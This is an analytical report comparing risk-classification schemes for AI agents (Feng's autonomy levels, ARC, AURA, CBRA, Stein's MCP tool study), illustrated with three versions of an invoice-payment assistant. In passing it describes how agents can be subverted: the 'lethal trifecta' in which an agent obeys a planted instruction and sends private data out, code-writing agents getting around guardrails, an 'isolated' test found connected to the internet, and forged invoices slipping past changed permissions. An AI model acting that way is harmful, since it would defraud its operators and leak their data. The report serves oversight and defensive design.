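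Version 1 of the invoice assistant is at L1. Versions 2 and 3 are both at L4, because each does the work and stops only for approval of consequential actions. The firm chose different actions to require approval in each version, so Feng's scale doesn't capture the most important difference between them. In a similar example, Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money unaided with an L4 agent that can do so after a simple approval, and they consider the two agents' risks similar.

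They also worry that approvers will stop paying attention. An employee who has seen 200 correct drafts from version 2 may approve the next one without reading it. Version 2 would then be no safer than version 3, and perhaps less safe, because the 500-euro limit doesn't apply to payments that a person approves.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should never build the most autonomous kind of agent. Their scale measures how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next level, the model chooses between two branches. Above that, it chooses a tool and its inputs, and higher still, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They define a fully autonomous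 agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints".

Their argument starts from a review of products, industry surveys and research that considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They found that it can increase both benefits and risks for efficiency and relevance, but mainly adds risk for privacy, safety and security. They also warn that an agent given access to a bank account to buy things for its owner could drain the account.

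The main question in setting a risk tier is whether an agent can write its own code. If it can't, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes new code might get around that block in a way its developers never considered, or override a guardrail. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy and think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

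Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they suggest two exceptions. One is work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. Somebody would have to demonstrate this for the particular task, and a user who can't follow the work may not know when to press the off switch. The other is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. This exception is more convincing, provided the environment really is closed. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, a configuration error had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet.

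Others object that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over AGI too, if anyone builds it. This is reasonable, but they do little to show that an AGI under human control could provide the same benefits.

A more practical problem is that it's unclear which systems they would forbid. Their scale puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include Claude Code even when a programmer approves every command. Their definition is narrower because it covers only systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", and a sandbox is such a constraint. Going by the scale, they would forbid a whole class of ordinary products. The narrower reading is probably fairer, and it requires limits that an agent's own code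 can't remove, which many people who want to build powerful agents could accept.

Mitchell's and Feng's top levels also differ. The calculator agent could be at Feng's L5 without ever writing code, while a coding agent that asks before running each command is at L4 or below. None of the invoice assistants writes code, so Mitchell and colleagues' argument wouldn't rule out any of them. The firm still needs a way to choose controls for the agents it is allowed to build.

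### ARC's twelve scores

Liu and colleagues designed their Agent Risk Classification framework (ARC) for this purpose. It is unrelated to the Agentic Risk & Capability framework by Khoo, Foo and Lee, which has the same initials.

In ARC, a reviewer gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions and separately chooses one of Feng's autonomy levels. L1 and L2 correspond to low risk, L3 and L4 to medium, and L5 to high. These rules determine the tier:

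- **Low:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. An autonomy level of L3 or L4 also raises a borderline case from low to medium.
- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5.

Low-risk agents need documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. For medium-risk agents, ARC's examples of controls are limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. High-risk agents need rigorous controls such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may need board approval before deployment. A separate checklist, which covers matters such as personal data and financial transactions, affects which controls ARC recommends but not the agent's tier.

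The table summarises the twelve dimensions and applies them to the invoice assistant. The scores in the last three columns are illustrative and do not come from Liu and colleagues.

| Dimension | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts and a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 | 2 |
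| Decision scope | One task | One department or function | Whole organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling (how errors build up over time) | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Read or advise | Create or change content | Execute full transactions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 | 2 | 3 |
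| Blast radius (how far harm could spread) | One user or a small group | A team or department | Whole organisation or the public | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Orchestrates fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
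| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or exceptionally valuable | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | None | Limited | Across sessions, or through inference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress (ways for data to leave) | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **13** | **17** | **21** |
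| **Average** | | | | **1.08** | **1.42** | **1.75** |
| **Tier** | | | | **Medium** | **Medium** | **High** |

Version 1 is medium risk only because invoices are confidential. Version 2 also gets 2 points for searching without approval, working in several steps, writing drafts and using several of the firm's systems. Version 3 can complete a payment through an outside bank, which gives it 3 points each for action authority and system reach. Its mistakes could also cost the department money that is hard to recover.

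The persistence scores are based on each version starting afresh with every invoice. A stricter reviewer might count the working history of a single job as session memory, which would add a point to each total but leave the tiers unchanged.

Data sensitivity could make a bigger difference. Some of the suppliers may be freelancers, whose invoices contain personal data. If the reviewer counts this as regulated data, the score rises to 3 and even the chat window becomes high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and under their rules, a disagreement over one score can decide the tier.

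Lowering version 3's payment limit from 500 euros to 50 wouldn't change its tier. Even if a reviewer argued that an agent with a limit doesn't have "full" authority to execute transactions, the connection to the bank would still score 3 for system reach. To bring version 3 down to the medium tier, the firm would have to remove both 3s, which would more or less turn it back into version 2.

A system's risk tier in ARC can differ from its classification under the EU's AI Act. Version 3 is high risk in ARC but probably not under the Act, while version 1 is medium risk in ARC but could be high-risk under the Act.

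#### Systems with several agents

A multi-agent system takes the highest risk tier of any agent in it. If the firm split version 3 into one agent that reads invoices, one that checks suppliers and one that pays, the payment agent would make the whole system high risk. This rule is sensible because if the first agent missed a forged invoice, the last one could pay it.

The inheritance rule doesn't cover risks that arise only when agents are combined. In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents sometimes produced more harmful programs than a single agent running on the same model. A team of medium-risk agents would still be rated medium, even if the agents were more harmful together. The control authority dimension helps if one agent orchestrates a large enough group to score 3, but not if the agents pass work along a chain. Liu and colleagues plan to extend ARC to cover multi-agent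 systems better.

### Why the average changes nothing

ARC's rules use both the highest score and the average, but the average never affects the result. The scores are whole numbers, so there are only three cases:

| Highest score | Possible averages | Tier from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Low |
| 2 | 1.08 to 2.00 | Medium |
| 3 | 1.17 to 3.00 | High |

An average of 1.5 or more rules out low risk, but an agent can reach it only by scoring 2 or 3 on at least one dimension, which already makes the agent medium or high risk. The average could matter only if ARC allowed fractional scores, for instance by averaging two reviewers' scores.

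Liu and colleagues' own examples don't support their reason for including the average, which is that it helps to distinguish medium from low risk. They score typical agents of seven types, and four have averages below 1.5: a coding assistant that only completes lines of code, a knowledge assistant, a transaction agent and a decision support system. The first three are medium risk because their highest score is 2. The decision support system averages 1.42 but is high risk because it scores 3 for data sensitivity. Liu and colleagues rightly present that last case as proof that relying on the average would hide a serious risk, but it also shows that the highest score alone determines the tier.

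The autonomy level adds little more, because an agent at L3 or L4 would normally score at least 2 for autonomy. L5 can matter if a reviewer counts an off switch as a way for a person to intervene and therefore gives the agent only 2 points. But the L5 rule also makes Feng's calculator agent high risk, even though it can only do arithmetic.

#### A crowded top tier

An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s is high risk, while Liu and colleagues' knowledge assistant is medium risk, even though both have a total of 14 and an average of 1.17. A museum chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, using only published information and no memory, would score 3 for blast radius because it is public-facing. Under ARC's rules, it would need the same tier of controls as a surgical robot.

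Very few agents can be low risk, because all twelve scores must be 1, which is only one of the 3¹² = 531,441 possible sets of scores. Liu and colleagues suggest in a separate guide to coding assistants that an autocomplete tool should be low risk, but the one they score comes out as medium because it uses confidential code and remembers the session.

It is easy, on the other hand, to reach the top tier. If an agent had only a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, and these chances were independent, the probability of at least one 3 would be

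1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

The true figure would probably be lower, because real scores aren't independent. An agent that can make payments, for example, usually also has access to outside systems. Still, four of Liu and colleagues' seven examples are high risk and none is low risk.

Even more of the seven examples would be in the top tier if the scores followed the rubric closely. The transaction agent gets 1 point for action authority, although its purpose is to execute transactions, which the rubric scores at 3. The knowledge assistant gets 1 point for blast radius, but one example of this type is a customer-facing agent, which should score 3. With these corrections, only the autocomplete tool would remain outside the top tier. A firm that compared version 3 with the published transaction agent might wrongly conclude that version 3 was medium risk.

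Liu and colleagues discuss whether ARC is too restrictive. They mention software that listens to medical consultations and takes notes. Britain's National Health Service adopted it despite its high-risk features, and it has made clinicians more efficient. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should cancel out a high-risk one, and that early warnings give developers time to build guardrails.

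This is a good reason to flag every 3, but not to give every flagged agent the same tier. If most of a firm's useful agents are high risk, the tier can't help it decide which to review first, and the board may approve the payment agent with as little scrutiny as the museum chatbot. The Responsible AI Institute, which publishes ARC, also issues third-party trust badges, so it has a commercial interest in a tier that calls for third-party validation. Buyers should know about this interest, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

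### Averaging and multiplying

Other schemes let low scores offset high ones. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use a weighted average to assess each action that an agent proposes. The score runs from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × risk) / sum of weights

AURA rates each risk from 0 to 1 and weights it by how important that kind of risk is. With the sample thresholds, it approves an action automatically if the overall score is below 30, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers the action to a person above 60.

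In their example, a web agent wants to submit a form with someone's personal data to an untrusted site. The risk is 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, but the overall score is 58, just below the threshold for referral to a person. So the agent has to confirm which email address to use and verify the user's identity before it submits the form. If the highest risk had determined the result, as in ARC, a person would have reviewed the action.

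The average can hide a much more serious problem. If one of twelve equally weighted risks is 1 and the others are 0, the score is

100 × 1/12 ≈ 8

and AURA approves the action. Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this by also calculating the variance, which measures how unevenly the risk is spread. For these twelve risks it is

(1/12) × (11/12) ≈ 0.076

which is slightly more than the 0.07 in the web form example. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the variance is high. However, their sample thresholds don't use the variance, so a firm would have to add that check itself.

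The weights can cause the same problem. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal risks, 40% to risks in the agent's field and 10% to risks specific to the action. If a risk specific to the action had the maximum score and all other risks scored zero, the total would be only 10 out of 100.

Scoring each action separately has an advantage over ARC, which gives the whole agent a single tier. With separate scores, Version 3 could read an email without delay but would have to wait before paying a new supplier.

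#### The Cloud Security Alliance's product

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four scores:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system, and impact is the most harm one incident could plausibly cause. On the printed scale of 1 to 3, the result ranges from 1 to 81.

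The Alliance's arithmetic needs correcting before anyone adopts its scoring method. The Alliance scores an agent that can change access rules in live systems as 3, 2, 3 and 3, and multiplies them to get 48. The correct product is 54, and no four scores from 1 to 3 can produce 48. The text also describes a five-point scale, but the printed scale has only three points.

Multiplying scores makes sense when risks reinforce one another. Li and colleagues describe a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services. An agent with all three can read a malicious instruction, obey it and send the data out. Removing one can prevent this attack, so it is reasonable for one improvement to reduce the whole score.

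An earlier post, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), recommends multiplication because small improvements can greatly reduce the total. Plausible scores for the invoice assistant show how this works:

| System | Criticality | Autonomy | Permission | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
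| Version 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Version 3 with no payment limit | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 36 |

The 500-euro limit is a useful control, and adding it reduces the score from 36 to 16, but ARC rates version 3 as high risk with or without it.

The Alliance describes its three tiers in words, without score ranges. Its examples of medium risk include a customer-service bot that issues refunds under preset rules and an agent that orders stock independently, so version 3 would probably be medium risk too. Under ARC's rubric, both examples would be high risk because they execute transactions.

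Multiplication can also make a dangerous system look fairly safe. The Alliance puts tools that recommend medication doses to doctors in its high tier, because a doctor who trusts a wrong answer could harm a patient. Such a tool might score 3 for criticality, 1 for autonomy, 2 for permission and 3 for impact, which multiply to 18. This is only two points more than the score of version 3, which can't physically hurt anyone. The tool's low autonomy reduces the product even though people may follow its advice.

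The three rules differ most when one risk is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

| Scheme | Rule | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Highest of twelve scores | 3 out of 3 | High risk |
| AURA | Average, assuming twelve equal weights | 8 out of 100 | Automatic approval, unless someone checks the variance |
| CBRA | Product of four scores | 3 out of 81 | No published cut-off, but near the bottom of the scale |

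ARC and CBRA also leave out most of what determines how likely an attack is to succeed. A newer model can make a browser agent far harder to attack, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview showed, but changing the model wouldn't alter any of ARC's twelve scores. The Alliance defends its focus on consequences by arguing that threats change while the potential impact of a failure stays the same. This is a good reason to set the tier by the worst plausible outcome, but a firm with limited time should probably start with the agent that is easiest to attack.

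A firm can use different rules for different decisions. The highest score works best for deciding whether an agent needs a careful review, because low scores elsewhere can't hide a serious risk. Within the high tier, ARC's otherwise unused average could help decide which agents to review first, though it would put version 3, at 1.75, ahead of a decision support system that handles patients' records, at 1.42. The Alliance recommends keeping the separate scores as well as the total, since two systems with the same total can have very different risks. For version 3, the separate scores are more useful than the tier because both of its scores of 3 come from the connection to the bank, which the firm can restrict or remove.

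## Checking a classification and keeping it current

In ARC, one disputed score can move an agent from the medium tier to the high tier. Before a firm relies on a tier or any other label, it should find out how often its reviewers disagree. It should also check that the labels match what its agents do, and review an agent's labels when the agent changes.

### Do different people give the same answer?

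The most direct test is to have people classify the same systems separately and count how often they agree. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, ran a version of this test on the tools that agents call, which developers often publish in packages called MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers. Stein had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A narrow-purpose server gives an agent access to something limited, such as one company's payment service, while a general-purpose server might let it use the whole web. Six people with advanced degrees in machine learning then labelled 100 servers each, and they agreed with the model 72% of the time.

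Some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two raters each call 70% of servers narrow but choose them at random. They will both say "narrow" 49% of the time and both say "general" 9% of the time, so they will agree on 58% of servers without having looked at any of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. For narrow versus general purpose, Stein reports a kappa of 0.3. Putting both figures into the formula and solving for chance agreement gives

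(0.72 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.6

So guessing would have produced about 60% agreement, and the raters' 72% was only 12 points higher, out of a possible 40. This assumes that the 72% and kappa describe the same comparison, which isn't certain. The 72% is agreement between people and the model, but Stein in places describes kappa as agreement among the people.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual minimum for acceptable agreement and counts 0.8 as strong agreement. The questions in the table all come from Stein's study, and only one of them reaches 0.6. The last column uses the same calculation and has the same uncertainty.

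| Question | Agreement with the model | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool perceive, reason or act? | 81% | 0.70 | 37% |
| What kind of work does the tool support? | 74% | 0.57 | 40% |
| How freely can the server make payments? | 83% | 0.42 | 71% |
| What kind of work does the server support? | 78% | 0.32 | 68% |
| Is the server narrow or general-purpose? | 72% | 0.30 | 60% |

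The payment question has the highest raw agreement but only a middling kappa, probably because most servers have nothing to do with payments. People seem to find it much easier to tell whether a tool changes something than whether it is general-purpose. This is another reason for a firm to base its controls on what an agent can do.

#### When one label is much more common

Raw agreement is most misleading for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people sorted 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They agreed about 97% of the time both on which records involved courts or law enforcement and on which involved protections against conflicts of interest. For courts, they both chose the same 50 records and disagreed on 8, which gives a kappa of 0.91. For conflicts of interest, they both chose just one record and disagreed on 9. Nearly all their agreement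 in that category was on records that plainly didn't belong, so kappa was only 0.17.

A firm with 300 agents might have the same problem if only a few can make payments. Its reviewers could agree on 97% of the agents and still disagree about most of the ones that can make payments.

Kappa can also understate agreement when one label dominates. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people answered a yes-or-no question about 120 agent runs. They agreed on 74.2%, with a kappa of 0.306, almost the same pattern as in Stein's study. Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.595 for the same answers. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gave each answer, which comes to about 63% here. AC1 uses 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers, which comes to about 36%. Stein's raters may therefore have agreed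 somewhat better than a kappa of 0.3 suggests.

Most firms have too few agents for either statistic to be stable. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven methods of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two, which gave a kappa of 0.74. One more exact match would have raised it to 0.87. With so few cases, the raw count of five matches out of seven is more informative than a statistic like kappa.

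The kappa of 0.74 also depends on counting small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Without that weighting, it was 0.53. Weighting makes sense for risk tiers, because confusing low with high is worse than confusing low with medium, but a firm should choose the weights before it sees the results.

#### What to do about disagreement

Hiring experts may not solve the problem. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks by how well AI could automate them and how much human involvement they needed. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.54 for the first rating and 0.51 for the second. A firm is likely to see similar disagreement about autonomy levels.

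When reviewers disagree, the categories are often at fault. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one person put 36 of 120 items in the "synthesis or reframing" category, while another put 16 there. The paper attributes the disagreement to how the categories were written, and notes that an automatic labeller can't be more reliable than the scheme it applies. So if a firm's reviewers can't agree on what "high autonomy" means, having a language model do the labelling won't solve the problem.

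Calculating agreement separately for each category helps identify which ones need clearer rules. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) did this after three people had classified 536 failures in multi-agent systems. The least reliable category, with a kappa of 0.374, covered agents that repeated themselves or stopped making progress, and the paper added an explicit rule for deciding what belonged there. Similarly, if the invoice firm's reviewers disagree about whether version 2 has write access, a rule that saving a draft payment counts as writing would settle the question for every later agent.

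### Independent ratings and second reviews

The AI Agent Index seems far more reliable than Stein's labels. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents and found discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields, or less than 3%. In Stein's work, the experts' labels for generality differed from the model's in 28% of cases.

But these figures measure different things. Stein's experts chose their own labels, while in the Index one person filled in a field and another reviewed it. A reviewer who sees a plausible answer may accept it even if they would have written something else. Many of the Index's fields record facts that anyone can look up, such as a product's price or where its developer is incorporated. Others contain free text, and two people can describe an agent's memory in different words and both be right. Free text has no fixed set of answers from which to calculate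 chance agreement, so a kappa for the whole Index would not make sense.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, also used a second reviewer, but for questions that needed more judgement. They looked for imprecise claims about AI in 91 research papers. The first reviewer flagged 148 passages, and the second removed 20 of the flags (14%). The second reviewer knew that a colleague had flagged each passage, and could remove flags but not add them. The 14% therefore doesn't measure how often two people working independently would have disagreed.

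A second review is a good way to catch mistakes, and it takes less work than classifying everything twice. But to test whether the categories are clear, two reviewers have to classify the same agents without seeing each other's answers. A firm could do this for a sample of its agents and use ordinary second reviews for the rest.

### Does the label match how people use the agent?

Evidence of how a tool is used is a better check on its label than agreement between two reviewers, who can both be wrong, especially if they relied on the same product description. Stein's study is the largest attempt so far to collect such evidence for agent tools.

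#### How Stein counted the tools

Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026 and found 73,338 candidates. After Stein removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly defined tools, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools in total.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET has 18,796 tasks, too many to fit in one prompt, so the model chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group within that field, then a single task. Stein relies mainly on the broad fields because the narrower matches were less reliable.

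To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads from two public software registries. These covered 3,854 of the servers.

#### What the tools do

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads.

Perception tools made up about half of all published tools and action tools only 36%, but action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of this growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The downloads suggest that developers increasingly want agents that change things, which someone looking only at the listings might miss.

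Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance is an exception, with more action tools than expected for such high-stakes work. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, so version 3 of the invoice assistant belongs to a small but fast-growing group.

#### What listings and downloads leave out

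A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent called its tools. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that read files and one that deletes them, a single installation counts as a use of all ten. The totals also depend heavily on a few popular servers. On one registry, the top 13 received 79% of downloads, so one wrong label could noticeably change the results.

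The data exclude private tools that companies build, and the download figures also leave out servers that run remotely and connectors that people add inside a chatbot. The download figures probably overstate software work, because developers are most likely to install tools this way. On Smithery, which also counts the use of remote servers, IT tools accounted for about 80% of use, compared with 90% of downloads.

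A tool's description may also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared descriptions with the underlying code and found that 9.93% of tools didn't match. At least one such tool appeared on 775 of the 2,214 servers, or 35%. If a firm connected an agent to three of these servers at random, the chance of getting at least one misdescribed tool would be about

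1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73%

Tool listings can still help with classification. Stein has a five-point scale for payments that suits the invoice assistant well:

| Grade | What the server can do | Closest version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments | Version 1, which has no tools |
| 1 | Show information about payments | None |
| 2 | Create a payment request without carrying it out | Version 2 |
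| 3 | Pay through another company's service | Version 3 |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example in cryptocurrency | None |

This scale separates versions 2 and 3, which several tests of agency fail to do. But it doesn't account for payment limits, so version 3 would get the same grade with a limit of 50,000 euros. It can also miss payments made with general-purpose tools. One of Stein's examples, a server that lets an agent run commands and control a computer's mouse and keyboard, gets a grade of 0 because it isn't meant for payments. An agent could still use it to pay somebody through a bank's website if an employee had left the account logged in.

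A firm can learn more about its own agents than Stein could about the public's, because its harness can log every tool call. If the log shows that employees mostly use version 2 to look up supplier complaints, "supplier payments" no longer fully describes its work. The firm should still keep a separate list of permissions, since a log can't show what an agent might do tomorrow. Anyone who tricks version 3 could use a tool that the agent has never called, and removing that tool is often the simplest solution.

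### When to classify an agent again

Even an accurate label can become outdated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ARC gives only a snapshot and advise users to repeat the assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. The table shows what to recheck after six common changes.

| Change | What to check again | Example from the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Field of work, possible actions, exposure to strangers | It gains a web search and reads pages that anyone can write |
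| Write access | Possible actions and whether a person can undo them | It can edit supplier records that it could previously only read |
| Lasting memory | What it stores and how long an error can persist | A forged invoice leaves a false note that it reads a month later |
| A stronger model | Test results and the limits that depended on weak performance | It finds a use for a tool that the old model handled badly |
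| Less approval | Autonomy and the largest loss possible without a person | Its payment limit rises from 500 to 5,000 euros |
| Power to create sub-agents | Combined permissions and limits | It starts three helpers that can each pay 500 euros |

Adding memory can raise an agent's risk level even if it gets no new tools. Long-term memory scores 3 in ARC, which would be enough to move version 2 from medium to high risk. Liu and colleagues describe a knowledge assistant that also moves from medium to high risk when it remembers users between sessions and works with regulated data.

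After the firm switches to a stronger model, its old test results no longer apply. The new model may resist attacks better but also be able to do more damage when one succeeds.

When an agent starts to need less human approval, the change is easy to miss because its list of tools stays the same. An employee who tires of approving commands may be able to turn off the approval prompts in a settings file.

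A limit that works for one agent can fail when there are sub-agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task that allows one purchase. If each agent has its own allowance, two agents can each buy the item. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent has to reserve the purchase before making it. For the invoice assistant, the firm could set one daily limit at the bank for all the helpers combined.

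#### Which changes need a full review

If every change led to a full review, employees would soon stop reporting small ones. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing what an agent is authorized to do before and after a change. By this standard, one new line in a permissions file might matter more than a large software update. The comparison also applies to changes from the agent's own learning, such as a new skill or a revised memory.

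Software can detect some of these changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that makes a digital fingerprint of an agent's model, instructions, tools and memory. The agent's credentials work only while the fingerprint matches the approved one, so any change to these requires a new authorisation. This could stop an agent that installs a plugin for itself, or a coding agent that adds a software package and gains all its abilities.

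The method would be exhausting to apply strictly. The fingerprint of an agent with lasting memory might change after every invoice, and correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions would stop all payments. A reasonable compromise would be to block version 3 automatically when its tools, permissions or payment limit change, and to send a notice when its model or instructions change. The firm would still need occasional scheduled reviews, because the owner of an outside tool can change what the tool does without changing its name or description.

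### A new permission under an old name

Suppose the firm lets version 3 pay only invoices that match an order approved by an employee. This is a good control, but employees often forget to enter their orders, so genuine invoices pile up. To clear the backlog, somebody gives the assistant permission to create missing orders.

A forged invoice for 480 euros then arrives. Before the change, the assistant would have found no matching order and asked a person. Now it creates an order from the details on the invoice, finds that the two match, and pays. The log still shows that the invoice passed the matching check, but the order no longer proves that anyone wanted to make the purchase.

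| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Invoice assistant | Invoice assistant |
| Field of work | Supplier payments | Purchasing and supplier payments |
| Actions without approval | Read, write drafts, pay up to 500 euros against an approved order | The same, plus create the order |
| Feng's autonomy level | L4 | L4 |
| ARC tier | High | High |

The assistant has become a purchasing agent as well as a payment agent. Its name, autonomy level, risk tier and grade on Stein's payment scale have not changed, so a firm that reviewed its controls only when the tier changed would leave them as they were. The change appears in the list of actions, and a reviewer who knows why the firm checks orders should recognise the danger. The assistant could safely draft missing orders if an employee had to approve them.

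### Common errors and their signs

Many classification errors leave visible traces in a firm's records.

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Classifying by product name | Two copies with different permissions share one entry |
| Rating the model instead of the deployment | The entry would stay the same if somebody removed every tool |
| Rating the parts but not the whole | Each agent has a spending limit, but nobody knows the limit for the team |
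| Trusting a description | The entry cites the vendor's website but no log, test or settings file |
| Treating missing information as good news | Reviewers read a blank field as "no" |
| Treating agents and general-purpose AI as the same thing | The form has one box for both |
| Keeping an old label | The last review is older than the latest change to the model, tools or approval settings |

Product names are unreliable partly because they often stay the same when the technology changes. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Perplexity both came out in 2022 and gained their agent features later. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the same problem with the word "chatbot", which has covered everything from scripted conversations to systems that can act as agents. They found that 55% of the papers they studied gave too little detail to tell what type of AI system was involved. In 41%,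 at least one conclusion went further than the type of system studied could support. A firm makes the same mistake if it approves "the chatbot" based on a review from before the chatbot had tools.

People often rate the model because that is the information they can find. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents that cover only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. When a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform's owner can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect how the model works. But the business knows which tools and permissions it has switched on, so its entry should start with those.

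The Index's annotators wrote "None found" if they could find no public information and "None" only if they had confirmed that something didn't exist. The distinction matters a lot for safety, where 135 of the Index's 240 fields had no public information. If the invoice firm can't find out whether a vendor has tested its agent against prompt injection, it should record "unknown" and ask the vendor or run a test.

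Even people who classify systems carefully can confuse agency with generality. Rystrøm and colleagues define agentic systems as a subset of general-purpose ones, but they also list self-driving cars, which are fairly narrow, as agentic.
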